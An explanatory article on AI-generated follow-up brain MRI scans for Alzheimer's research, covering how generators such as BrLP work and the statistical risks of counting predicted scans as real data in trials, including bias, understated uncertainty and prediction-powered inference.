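# Clinical risks of using AI-synthesised follow-up brain scans in place of real longitudinal data

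## What a synthesised follow-up scan is and what it would replace

A synthesised follow-up scan is a computer-generated image of how a person's brain may look at a later date. A generative model produces it from a real magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, called the baseline scan, and a few facts about the person, such as age, sex and diagnosis. The result is a complete three-dimensional image, so software that measures brain structures on real scans can also measure them on this one. Most work on the subject concerns Alzheimer's disease, which destroys brain tissue so slowly that researchers need years of scans to follow it.

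Developers of these models, here called generators, propose using the generated images where a real follow-up scan (one taken of the same person at the later date) is missing, late or expensive. Some proposals include clinical trials, where a generated scan can do harm without entering a patient's record. A trial that counts generated scans as real ones could pass a drug that does nothing or reject one that works, and most of the people harmed would not have taken part in the trial.

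### Why studies scan the same people more than once

Brain size varies considerably among healthy people of the same age, so one scan isn't enough to tell whether a small hippocampus has shrunk or was always small. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the temporal lobe that memory depends on and that Alzheimer's disease damages early. A second scan some years later can show which is true, because it can be compared with the first. Cohort studies therefore scan the same people repeatedly. The best known is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private partnership that began in 2003, and most of the generators described below were trained on its scans. Trials also use repeated scans, because if a drug protects brain tissue, the brains of people taking it should shrink more slowly than those of people on placebo.

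Measuring the shrinkage, or atrophy, takes several steps. Software evens out the brightness of each scan, strips away the skull and aligns the brain to a standard template. A segmentation program then labels every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) as hippocampus, ventricle, grey matter and so on, and adds up the voxels in each structure to get its volume. Analysts correct for head size so that they can compare large and small people. Wan, Jafrasteh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling*, then compute the relative change between two scans as

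$$\Delta V_{\text{rel}} = \frac{V_{\text{follow-up}} - V_{\text{baseline}}}{V_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

A negative value means atrophy. Fluid-filled spaces such as the lateral ventricles instead widen as the tissue around them disappears. Among 93 ADNI participants who went from normal cognition to Alzheimer's disease between their two scans, the lateral ventricles grew by 62% on average. Changes in solid tissue are much smaller, so a small measurement error can hide much of the change. For example, a hippocampus that shrinks from 3.00 to 2.91 millilitres loses 3% of its volume. If the segmentation program overestimates the second volume by 1%, the measured loss is about 2%, a third less than the true loss.

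A volume measurement reduces a whole brain structure to one number. Shiferaw, Farki and colleagues (2026), in *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction*, subtract one map of grey-matter density from another, voxel by voxel, which shows where tissue was lost and how much. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Individualized Aging Brains in Health and Disease with Generative Models*, note that brain structures often change shape before they lose measurable volume. Both are reasons to generate an entire scan, even though forecasting hippocampal volume alone would be far easier.

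Follow-up scans may be missing because participants withdraw, move away or die, or because the study runs out of money. People with advancing dementia may no longer be able to travel to the scanner or lie still in it. If a hospital replaces its scanner partway through a study, analysts cannot easily compare the second scan with the first, because differences between the machines can look like changes in the brain. Fu and colleagues name logistics, expense and missing data as the standing problems of longitudinal research on Alzheimer's disease. In the ADNI scans that Shiferaw and colleagues assembled, 1,434 people have a pair of scans two years apart, 448 have a pair five years apart, and only 103 have a pair ten years apart. Dropout accounts for some unknown part of this fall, since the counts do not separate people who left from people who joined too recently to have a ten-year scan. If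 the people who drop out are the ones declining fastest, the remaining scans understate how fast the disease progresses.

### How BrLP turns one scan into a later one

Brain Latent Progression (BrLP), which appeared in 2025, is a useful example because it splits the task into parts that can be inspected one at a time, and because developers of rival models still use its accuracy as a benchmark. Its dataset contains 11,730 scans of 2,805 people from ADNI and two similar collections, AIBL from Australia and OASIS-3 from the United States. Four-fifths of those people formed the training cohort, and BrLP learned everything it can predict about ageing or disease from them.

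At a resolution of 1.5 millimetres, each scan holds about 2.2 million voxels, which is too many to work on directly. BrLP therefore begins with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the scan $x$ into a short code, or latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds the scan from the latent. Each latent has 15,360 numbers, roughly one for every 140 voxels. BrLP does all its forecasting on these latents, and the decoder turns the final one into an image.

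A diffusion model makes the codes. During training the developers take the code $z_0$ of a real scan and mix random noise $\epsilon$ into it over as many as 1,000 steps, so that at step $t$

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise takes over. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy code and has to estimate the noise in it. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$. Once the network can do this at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a clean code remains. The letter $c$ stands for the conditions that steer the process: age, sex, cognitive status (normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease) and the volumes of five brain regions. With these alone the model would produce a plausible brain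 for, say, a 75-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. It would be nobody's brain in particular.

A ControlNet, an additional network that works alongside the diffusion model, ties the output to one person. The developers freeze the diffusion model and train the ControlNet on pairs of scans taken of the same person at different ages. The ControlNet receives the code of the earlier scan while the diffusion model reconstructs the later one. In effect, it learns to carry over the person's own anatomy, including the pattern of folds, the outline of the ventricles and the brain's overall proportions.

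Before BrLP generates an image, a separate auxiliary model predicts the volumes of the five regions (hippocampus, amygdala, cerebral cortex, cerebral white matter and lateral ventricles) at the target age, and BrLP puts these predictions into $c$. For a person with one scan, the auxiliary model is a regression on age, sex, diagnosis and current volumes. If several earlier scans exist, BrLP uses Disease Course Mapping, which fits an average disease trajectory to the person's history. This method estimates how many years earlier or later than average the person's disease began, and how much faster or slower than average it advances (Scardace, Ingala and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting*).

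Each run starts from fresh random noise, so two runs on the same person give slightly different brains, and a series of predicted ages can jump about in an unnatural way. BrLP smooths this out by running the process $m$ times, 64 in most of its developers' experiments, and averaging the codes before decoding:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The averaging makes the forecast more accurate, but it also means that the finished scan shows something near the middle of the many possible futures for this brain. It leaves out the variation around that middle seen in real people. BrLP can report the spread of the $m$ codes as a measure of uncertainty, but the scan does not display it.

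A synthesised scan takes its anatomy and starting volumes from the individual, but the change it shows is based mainly on the training cohort. Two 72-year-old women with mild cognitive impairment and the same five regional volumes receive the same predicted volumes for age 78, even if one will be in a nursing home by then and the other will still be driving. The image model may detect other differences in their anatomy, but it can only translate those into changes it found in similar brains in the training cohort. The forecast directly includes a person's own rate of decline only when they have several earlier scans. The user also sets the target age and diagnosis, so BrLP will turn a 29-year-old man's scan into his brain at 80 with Alzheimer's disease on request.

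A model can take follow-up age and diagnosis as inputs and still produce scans that depend little on them. Wan and colleagues tested this in 50 ADNI participants by replacing one input at a time with a neutral value and measuring how much the generated scan's error increased relative to the real scan. Neutralising the follow-up age raised BrLP's error by 4.4%, and neutralising the diagnosis raised it by about 10%. For their own generator, the increases were 138% and 36%. The test was run by developers of a competing model, and its error measure averages over the whole image, where most voxels barely change between visits, so it cannot settle what happens in the hippocampus. But it suggests that BrLP's output depends heavily on the baseline scan and only weakly on the inputs that should influence the predicted change.

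### Other ways to build a generator

Earlier generators mostly used adversarial training, in which a network that produces images is trained against one that distinguishes them from real ones. The main example for brain ageing is 4D-DANI-Net, described by Ravi, Blumberg and colleagues (2022) in *Degenerative adversarial neuroimage nets for brain scan simulations*. To save memory, it trains a separate model for each horizontal slice of the brain, keeps the slices consistent by adjusting their training together, and rebuilds a sharp three-dimensional scan from the stack. Its training partly builds in decline. One term penalises any voxel that grows brighter with age, because brightness is used as a proxy for tissue density. Another pulls each region towards the average course for its age and diagnosis, and when Ravi and colleagues fitted those courses, they discarded as outliers the time points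 at which a region's intensity rose. The training therefore discourages the model from producing brains that stay the same or appear to recover. Atrophy measured on such a scan partly reflects the designers' assumption of decline, which is reasonable for an untreated neurodegenerative disease.

Deformation methods warp the existing scan and produce no new tissue, so they cannot show a new lesion. InBrainSyn, the generator that Fu and colleagues describe, learns an average brain for each age, once for healthy people and once for people with Alzheimer's disease. It works out the smooth warp that carries, for example, the average 70-year-old brain to the average 75-year-old one, adapts that warp to the individual's anatomy and applies it to the baseline scan. Because the warp is smooth and reversible, structures cannot tear, merge or vanish. The change is a population average by construction.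 The person's scan determines only where that change is applied, and the user chooses the healthy or the diseased course.

The diffusion models of 2026 keep the general approach of BrLP and rearrange its parts. Wan and colleagues drop both the ControlNet and the auxiliary model and feed the baseline code, the noisy follow-up code and the clinical facts into a single network, while a segmentation program checks during training that grey and white matter end up in the right places. Shiferaw and colleagues predict only the difference between the two scans, in one step instead of many, and add it to the baseline map:

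$$\hat{x}_{\text{follow-up}} = x_{\text{baseline}} + \widehat{\Delta x}$$

Their formula shows that a large part of a synthesised follow-up scan repeats the baseline scan, and only the second term is a forecast. This holds for every generator here. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ProgFormer*, start from the same observation, that most of a person's brain stays stable between visits while disease alters small areas. They worry that compressing the scan into a code blurs those small areas, so their model works directly on the voxels. Scardace and colleagues instead build on BrLP. Their version learns from MRI, scans of tau (a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease), a clinical dementia rating and a risk gene. In use, it needs only the baseline MRI, the gene result and basic patient details, and it estimates the future tau level and dementia rating itself.

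### Five proposed uses

The proposals differ a good deal in how much they ask of the generated scan. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Use | What the generated scan does | Real follow-up scans that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prognostic covariate | Supplies a predicted value that sharpens the analysis of real outcomes | All |
| Enrichment | Helps to choose who enters the trial | All, from the people chosen |
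| Filling missed visits (imputation) | Stands in for individual scans that nobody acquired | Most |
| Completing research datasets | Supplies whole stretches of later time points for other researchers | Some |
| Synthetic control arm | Stands in for the outcomes of some or all untreated participants | Those of the treated group and of any remaining placebo group |

A prognostic covariate is a prediction from baseline data that statisticians add to the analysis of a randomised trial. Every participant still has the follow-up scan. If $Y_i$ is the atrophy that participant $i$ really shows, $T_i$ is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and $m_i$ is the atrophy that the generator predicted, the analysis fits

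$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta T_i + \gamma m_i + e_i$$

and reads the drug's effect from $\beta$. A good prediction soaks up some of the natural differences between people and makes $\beta$ more precise. A useless one gets a $\gamma$ near zero and costs next to nothing, because random allocation has already made sure that $m_i$ has nothing to do with who received the drug. Strictly speaking this use needs a number and no image.

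Enrichment means choosing participants who are more likely to show a measurable effect. Scardace and colleagues argue for it because a trial can only detect the benefit of a drug that slows decline in people who would otherwise decline before the trial ends. BrLP's developers have tried enrichment as a way to make trials less likely to miss a real effect. The outcome data are still real, but poor predictions would lead a trial to recruit the wrong people and waste their time. Even good predictions would leave doctors unsure whether the result applies to patients who decline slowly.

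If a participant is scanned at the start of a study and after one year but misses the two-year visit, the study team could generate a two-year scan and measure it like any other. The predicted volume would then become part of the study's result. Ravi and colleagues list recovering missing images in longitudinal studies as one purpose of their simulator. The same method could fill gaps across a whole research dataset. A team with ADNI's two-year pairs could generate ten-year scans for the more than 1,300 people who lack a ten-year pair in the set that Shiferaw and colleagues used, then share the enlarged dataset. Other researchers may then study ageing or train new models on data in which generated scans far outnumber real ones at the later ages.

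The synthetic control arm relies most heavily on prediction, and the term "digital twin" usually comes up in this context. In trials, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular participant would fare without the treatment. *Enhancing randomized clinical trials with digital twins* (Akbarialiabad, Pasdar and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each real participant a twin whose disease progresses under standard care, with the twins replacing some or all of the placebo group. It also describes a possible virtual treatment group, which would add the drug's expected effect to the prediction. The paper uses "digital twin" more broadly as well, for models that update continuously with data from the patient. A generated brain scan does not update this way, because the generator computes it once from what was known at the start.

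Any error in the twins biases the estimated treatment effect. If treated participants lose 3% of hippocampal volume and their twins lose 4%, the drug appears to have prevented one percentage point of loss. But if similar people would also have lost 3% without treatment, the drug did nothing, and the apparent benefit came entirely from the generator's error.

### The case that developers make

Developers and advocates mostly cite cost, ethics and the failure rate of trials. Ravi and colleagues argue that collecting more scans is sometimes infeasible or too expensive, and that it is difficult to recruit the right patients at the right time. They also raise the prospect of a "virtual placebo". Fu and colleagues suggest that a predicted ageing course could act as a "virtual control" when a patient receives a drug.

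Akbarialiabad and colleagues apply the argument most broadly, to trials in general. They report that about 80% of trials have delays in enrolling patients, and that each month of slow enrolment can cost around 500,000 dollars in extra expense and unrealised revenue. Only one in ten compounds that enter clinical trials is approved. They argue that twins would let trials reach an answer sooner and with fewer participants, and would keep patients from spending months on a placebo or an ineffective drug.

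These are serious considerations, because Alzheimer's trials are slow and someone with early dementia who spends the trial on placebo does not get that time back. The figures show how large the problem is, but not that predicted patients solve it. They come from industry estimates and from medicine at large, and none are specific to brain imaging. Akbarialiabad and colleagues concede that twins cannot fully replace direct testing of new treatments, and that twins built from trial data may reflect only the narrow range of people who join trials. The arguments also support different uses of predicted patients. Enrichment or a prognostic covariate could reduce the number of failed trials while still scanning every participant, but taking people off placebo altogether requires a synthetic control arm.

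### Prediction and measurement

Underneath all five uses lies a difference between a predicted scan and an acquired one that has nothing to do with image quality. Write $X$ for everything known at baseline: the scan, the person's age, sex and diagnosis, perhaps a genetic test. Write $U$ for whatever happens afterwards that $X$ does not determine, such as a stroke, a new medicine, or a disease that speeds up for reasons nobody could see in the first scan. The real follow-up scan $Y$ depends on both. The generated scan $\hat{Y}$ depends on $X$ and on the random noise $\epsilon$ that the program draws:

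$$Y = f(X, U), \qquad \hat{Y} = g(X, \epsilon)$$

The expression for $\hat{Y}$ does not contain $U$. Even a flawless generator with unlimited training data would only give the best possible forecast from $X$, so a researcher who already had $X$ and the generator would learn nothing new about this person's later years by running it. The training cohort does add knowledge, sometimes a lot, about how other people with a similar $X$ tend to fare. Scardace and colleagues acknowledge the limits of forecasting from $X$ when they list undocumented treatments, lifestyle changes and other illnesses as reasons to treat the future brain as a range of possibilities. They also say that their model's estimates of tau and dementia rating are no substitute for a real tau scan or a formal assessment. The same reasoning applies to the MRI scan it generates.

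In practice, it can be unclear whether information belongs to $X$ or $U$, so it helps to check what a generator receives. Wan and colleagues give theirs the person's diagnosis at the follow-up date, which suits their aim of simulating what would happen if a healthy person developed Alzheimer's disease. It could also suit a missed scan where the patient did see a doctor. But nobody has that diagnosis at the start of a trial, so a test that supplies it overstates how accurate the forecast would be. Scardace and colleagues take the diagnosis only from the baseline visit for this reason, and Ding and colleagues use the last one on record. Filling a gap between two real scans is different. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier method that interpolates between a person's first and last scans, where the last scan does contain part of $U$ because it was acquired after the events in question.

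In a drug trial, treatment starts after baseline, so a participant's response to the drug belongs to $U$. If a treated participant misses the final visit and the study team substitutes a scan from a generator trained only on untreated people, that scan shows the brain the participant would probably have had without the drug. Each such substitution pulls the treated group's average towards the untreated group's and can hide a benefit. It can also hide damage the drug did to the participant's brain, which only a real scan could have shown.

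## What statistical theory and simulation say about analysing predicted scans as data

If brain volumes measured from generated scans are combined with those from real scans, a test comparing drug with placebo treats them all as observations of patients. The generated volumes are predictions, and statisticians can calculate the consequences of treating them as observations. Most of their work concerns tables of numbers rather than images or dementia, but it applies here because software turns each scan into a number in a table.

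### How predictions differ from observations

Predictions vary less than real outcomes do. Suppose that a group of patients loses 4% of hippocampal volume over two years on average, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance of a person from the average) of 2 percentage points. Some of that variation follows from what is known at baseline, $X$, and the rest comes from later events. The total splits into these two parts:

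$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

A generator that gives each person the best possible forecast reproduces only the predictable part of the variation between patients. If its forecasts have an SD of 1 percentage point and real losses have an SD of 2, three-quarters of the variance is lost, even though the average may be exactly right. If losses follow a bell curve with a mean of 4%, about 67 in 1,000 real patients lose more than 7%, but only about 1 in 1,000 forecasts shows a loss that large. A researcher looking for a small group harmed by the drug would find almost nobody among the generated scans. BrLP averages its output over 64 runs, which moves it towards this kind of forecast. A generator that draws one random outcome per person can restore the spread, but it may assign an 8% loss to a different patient from the one who had it.

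Predictions also share an error. A generator learns from one finite training cohort, and a different cohort would have produced a slightly different generator. If this one underestimates loss by half a point, it does so for every missing participant at once. The prediction for person $i$ is then

$$\hat{Y}_i = E[Y_i \mid X_i] + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is particular to that person. Averaging over $n$ people shrinks the $e_i$ part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $b$ as it was.

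The standard error estimates how far a result would typically move if the team repeated the study with new people. It is calculated from the scatter among the rows, and it shrinks when predictions replace real values. The smaller standard error would be legitimate if the generator were exactly right on average, because an average of predictions does vary less from sample to sample. But the generator's average error, $b$, shifts every row by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the scatter and the standard error doesn't include it. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) lists bias from a wrong model and uncertainty that analysts ignore among the main hazards of treating synthetic data as real.

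### Why scans are missing and how analysts fill the gaps

Whether filling gaps can work at all depends on why the scans are missing. Data are missing completely at random when absence has nothing to do with the participant, as when a scanner breaks down. They are missing at random (a confusing name) when absence depends only on things the team has recorded. Older participants may skip more visits, for instance, but among people with the same age, baseline scan and diagnosis, those who stayed away would have declined just like those who came. Data are missing not at random when absence still depends on the unseen outcome after the team has taken all its records into account. If $S=1$ marks a person who had the follow-up scan, then

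$$P(S=1 \mid X, Y) = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{missing completely at random} \\ \pi(X) & \text{missing at random} \\ \pi(X, Y) & \text{missing not at random} \end{cases}$$

If a patient's dementia advances so fast that the family stops travelling to the clinic, the case belongs in the last row unless the patient's records show the decline. The available data cannot show which row applies, because a test would need the missing scans. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to justify their assumption from the study's design and outside knowledge, since statistical tests can compare only the recorded characteristics of people with and without outcomes.

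In an invented example, 100 patients look alike at baseline, but 80 will lose 3% and 20 will lose 8%, an average of 4%. All the slow decliners return for the second scan, but only half of the fast ones do, so the average among the 90 who return is 3.56%. A generator trained on an earlier cohort with the same pattern of dropout predicts a 3.56% loss for the ten who are absent. The dataset now has 100 rows, but its average is still 3.56%. The bias remains, and a later user has less reason to suspect it because the gaps have been filled.

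Analysts using single imputation fill each gap with one value and then treat the data as complete. Zhao and Candès (2025) tested this approach in *Imputation-Powered Inference* by hiding values in American census records completely at random, the most favourable kind of missingness. They filled the gaps with a standard machine-learning method and estimated how income rises with schooling. Their 90% confidence intervals should have contained the true value nine times in ten, but fewer than 20% did over 1,000 repetitions. Discarding every incomplete record gave wider intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

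Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin formalised, is the classical remedy. The analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, analyses each completed dataset separately and combines the answers. With $M$ completed datasets, the variance of the final estimate is

$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) B$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average variance within the datasets and $B$ is the variance between their estimates. $B$ measures how much the answer depends on what the analyst put in the gaps. Single imputation in effect sets it to zero.

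For $B$ to be large enough, the filled-in values have to reflect uncertainty about the model as well as chance in each person's future. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe a procedure in which the analyst first draws a version of the model from the range that the training data allow, then draws the missing outcomes from that version. Running BrLP 64 times on one person changes the random noise but uses the same trained network, so even 64 separate scans would not capture uncertainty about the model. A better approximation would need several generators, each trained on a different resample of the cohort. Multiple imputation also assumes a correct model and data missing at random, and Zhao and Candès cite earlier work in which it failed when either assumption was violated.

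### Three invented trials

Simple arithmetic shows what these errors do to a trial. Suppose that a drug reduces brain volume loss by $\delta$ percentage points, and that a generator trained on untreated people predicts a loss that differs by $b$ from what untreated people really lose. The team fills in a share $p_T$ of the scans in the treated group and a share $p_C$ in the control group, and the scans are missing completely at random. If the team counts the generated scans as real, the benefit that it will find on average is

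$$(1-p_T)\,\delta + (p_C - p_T)\,b$$

The first term is the true benefit, reduced by the presence of generated scans in the treated group. The generator's error affects the estimate in proportion to the difference between the two groups' shares of generated scans.

| Trial | True benefit (points) | Generator's error (points) | Treated scans filled in | Control scans filled in | Apparent benefit (points) |
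|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 30% | 10% | 0.1 |
| C, loss underestimated | 0 | −0.5 | 0% | 100% | −0.5 |
| C, loss overestimated | 0 | +0.5 | 0% | 100% | +0.5 |

In trial A the drug works. People on placebo lose 4% and people on the drug lose 3%. The generator is faultless at its own task and predicts 4% for everyone. In the treated group, 70% of participants contribute their real 3% and the rest a predicted 4%, so the mean is

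$$0.7 \times 3\% + 0.3 \times 4\% = 3.3\%$$

The placebo mean stays at 4%, and the measured effect shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7 points. This never makes a useless drug look good, but it understates harm in the same proportion as benefit. If the drug had sped up the loss to 5%, the trial would show 0.7 points of extra loss instead of the true 1.0. Improving the generator's predictions of untreated decline would not help, because they are already perfect in this example.

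In trial B, the drug has no effect and both groups lose an average of 4%, but the generator predicts an average loss of 3.5%. Suppose 30% of the treated group and 10% of the control group have a generated scan, perhaps because side effects or extra appointments led more treated people to miss the real one. The mean loss becomes 3.85% in the treated group and 3.95% in the control group, so the drug appears to reduce the loss by 0.10 points. With 1,000 people per arm, and an SD of 2 points for real losses and 1 for predicted ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.083 points. In a conventional test, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 0.16 points here. If the estimates were centred on zero, 5% of such trials would produce a type I error, the conclusion that a treatment has an effect when it has none. Because they are centred on 0.10,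 about 23% do. With 4,000 people per arm, the rate would be about 67%, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias.

In trial B, the generator's error would have cancelled out if the two groups had missed equal numbers of scans. It cannot cancel out in trial C, because every treated participant has a real scan and every control is generated, so the whole of $b$ enters the result. If the generator predicts a 3.5% loss of brain volume where untreated people really lose 4%, a drug with no effect appears to cause an extra half a percentage point of loss. The same error made the drug look helpful in trial B, where most of the generated scans were in the treated group. If the generator instead predicts 4.5%, the ineffective drug in trial C appears to protect the brain. With 100 people per arm and the same SDs, about 61% of such trials would report a false effect, and with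 1,000 per arm practically all would. The team can generate as many controls as it likes, but adding more narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

### Simulated error rates

The size of $b$ in these trials is assumed. Researchers can measure it for an actual generator only by comparing the generator's output with real follow-up scans. In simulation studies, they instead train a generator on data whose true properties they know and count how often the analysis gives a wrong answer.

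In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) simulated a clinical population with five variables (age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death) and drew samples of 50 to 5,000 people. They trained several generators on each sample and used each one to produce an artificial dataset of the same size, repeating this 200 times for every sample size. They then tested the hypothesis that the mean age equalled its true value, which a sound test should reject in 5% of runs.

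Tests on the artificial data rejected the true hypothesis too often, and for the deep generators, which are built from neural networks, the error rate rose with sample size. One of these was CTGAN, an adversarial generator for tables. The ordinary standard error of the mean age in its data was 46% too small with 50 people and 79% too small with 5,000. A standard error 79% too small would on its own make a test reject a true hypothesis about two times in three. The usual formula assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, as it did in the real samples. In CTGAN's data it fell more slowly, as $n^{-0.40}$ for mean age and $n^{-0.34}$ for the mean of the biomarker, so the formula understated the uncertainty by more as the sample grew.

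CTGAN's data also showed almost none of the effect of therapy on death, with either 50 or 5,000 people. Decruyenaere and colleagues had tuned the generator with a score of statistical similarity that compares one variable at a time, so it doesn't measure relationships between variables. The data passed this quality check even though an analysis of them would have missed the therapy's effect on death.

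They also tried a known correction, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$ for $m$ artificial records made from $n$ real ones. It brought the error rate back to about 5% for simpler statistical generators but failed for the deep-learning ones. A case study with census records had similar results. Only 12% of the 95% confidence intervals from CTGAN's data contained the true mean age, and the correction raised this to 13%.

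Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test diffusion models, which most of the newer brain-scan generators use. They expect the same problem there, because developers tune every deep model to a general criterion such as prediction error and cannot tune it to every quantity that somebody may later want to estimate. They did not test that expectation, so the 12% is not a forecast for brain scans. The experiment also generated its artificial people from scratch, whereas a follow-up generator starts from a real person's anatomy and has less to generate.

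Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, tested something closer to a synthetic control arm. They simulated 100 trials, each with 300 treated people and 300 controls, where the outcome was the time until an event such as death. They trained four generators on all, two-thirds or one-third of the controls, and had each produce control groups of 300. They compared the treated group with the generated controls using the standard test for survival curves. They had set the drug's effect at zero in some trials and at increasing strengths in others, so they could count false findings and missed effects.

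Every generator produced too many false findings, including the two that Chassat and colleagues designed. Those two had scored better than the other generators on resemblance to real data, both in the simulations and on records from four phase III trials in cancer and HIV. The chance of detecting a real effect was often far from what theory predicts for a trial of that size.

They then tried to fix this by generating 200 control groups for each trial and keeping the one whose survival curve best matched the real controls, which helped considerably. When the time at which people left the study did not depend on their characteristics, a generator trained on only 100 real controls came close to the power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) expected from 300. But false findings were still somewhat too frequent when the generated group was larger than the real one, and became more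 frequent as the difference in size grew. Part of the added power may therefore have come from a test that reports effects too readily. The method also needs real controls to match against, so a trial that had replaced all of them could not use it.

In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a further difficulty for teams running actual trials. When synthetic images are added to a diagnostic model's training set, developers can test on real patients whether the model has improved. A team that adds synthetic patients to a trial has no such check, because the drug's true effect is what the trial is meant to find. Advocates of generated patients have tested them by repeating trials whose results they already had, but Kulynych and colleagues reply that this isn't possible in a real trial that has failed to recruit enough people. They conclude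 that the guarantee has to come from the method of analysis.

### Prediction-powered inference

Such methods exist, and they are the best answer to everything said so far. Abdel-Azim and colleagues distinguish analyses that treat synthetic data as real from analyses that use them only to assist real data. Multiple imputation and prognostic covariate adjustment have been around longest, but prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, makes the logic easiest to see. To estimate the average loss in a group, the analyst takes the mean prediction for everyone and adds the mean error among those who really had the scan:

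$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{everyone}} \hat{Y}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{\text{scanned}} \big(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group and $n_s$ is the number with a real follow-up scan. If the generator is off by half a point for everyone, the second term measures that half point and removes it.

In the treated group of trial A, the mean predicted loss is 4%. The scanned participants lost 3%, one point less than predicted, so the corrected estimate is $4 - 1 = 3\%$. In the placebo group the prediction was correct, so the estimate stays at 4%. Together, the two estimates recover the full benefit of 1.0 points, even though the generator has no information about the drug. In trial B the generator predicts a loss of 3.5%, but the scanned participants in both groups lost 4%. Both corrected estimates are therefore 4%, which removes the false benefit.

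The correction can't be used in Trial C, because no control had a real scan and so there is nothing to average in the second term. The team can't estimate the correction from the treated group either, because the generator's error there is mixed with any effect of the drug.

*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) traces the method's structure to 1990s work on missing data and to studies that used a cheap measurement in place of an expensive one. It argues that predictions are worth using, even though they add no information to their inputs, because a model trained on a large outside dataset may capture far more about how $X$ relates to $Y$ than researchers could estimate from one trial's participants.

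How much this saves depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with real differences between people. The table below shows four analyses of trial A with 100 people per arm. Real losses have an SD of 2 and predicted losses an SD of 1, with a correlation of 0.5.

| Analysis of trial A | Average estimated benefit (points) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 per arm have real scans | 1.0 | 94% |
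| 70 per arm have real scans; the rest are left out | 1.0 | 84% |
| 70 real and 30 generated scans, all counted as real | 0.7 | 79% |
| 70 real scans, with prediction-powered inference | 1.0 | 87% |

Counting the generated scans as real leaves this trial with less power than ignoring the missing participants altogether. The proper method does better than either, but by a modest amount. For forecasts that are correct on average at every predicted level, up to a constant error, the number of real scans that would give the same precision is

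$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_s}{1-(1-\pi)\rho^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people scanned and $\rho$ the correlation between predicted and real loss. With 70 people scanned out of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 76. Thirty generated scans have done the work of six real ones. With a correlation of 0.9 they would do the work of about 22.

Poor predictions can make matters worse. When predictions exist for many more people than have real outcomes, Song and colleagues show that the method beats the real data alone only if

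$$\text{Var}(\hat{Y}) < 2\,\text{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})$$

and the version that averages over everyone obeys this rule whatever share was scanned. With the SDs used above, forecasts that correlate at 0.2 with the truth would fail it, and the analyst would lose precision by using them. Later versions fix this. One gives the predictions a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data, so that useless forecasts receive a weight near zero. The version that Ji and colleagues propose first recalibrates the predictions against the real outcomes, which helps when the model comes from a different population. In large samples it is never less precise than the real outcomes alone. With few real scans even these safeguards can cost a little precision, since the analyst has to estimate the weight itself from a handful of people.

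*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of protection when analysts pool real and synthetic data. The analyst runs the test three times: on the real data at the usual 5% level, on the real data at a looser level such as 7%, and on the pooled data at 5%. A finding counts if it is significant in the first test, or in both the second and the third. In this example, the rate of false findings cannot exceed 7%, however bad the synthetic data are. But the procedure can never find an effect that the looser test on the real data would miss. A team that wants to cap the rate at 5% must set the looser test at 5% and the first test at a stricter level, so it will never have more power than a plain 5% test on its real scans.

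### What the correction requires

Prediction-powered inference needs baseline data from every participant, because the generator has to make a prediction for each of them. It also needs a generator trained on other people. If the scanned participants were in the training cohort, the generator fits them unusually well, so its errors look too small and the correction is too small. Song and colleagues measured this effect using data on house prices at 46,418 locations. When they trained a prediction model on 1,000 outside records plus the same 1,000 records that they later used for the correction, 90% confidence intervals for two of the coefficients contained the true value only about half the time. The intervals were about a third as wide as those from the real data alone, which made the estimates look more precise than they were. With a model trained only on the outside records, coverage returned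 to about 90%.

This directly affects Alzheimer's research because so many generators were trained on ADNI. A team that used one of them to fill gaps in ADNI would probably be reusing the generator's training data. The team could instead split the participants into groups and predict each group's scans with a generator trained on the other groups. This takes minutes for a regression model but a great deal of computation for a diffusion model trained on thousands of three-dimensional scans, and Zhao and Candès's version needs at least 50 to 100 rounds of retraining to compute its confidence intervals.

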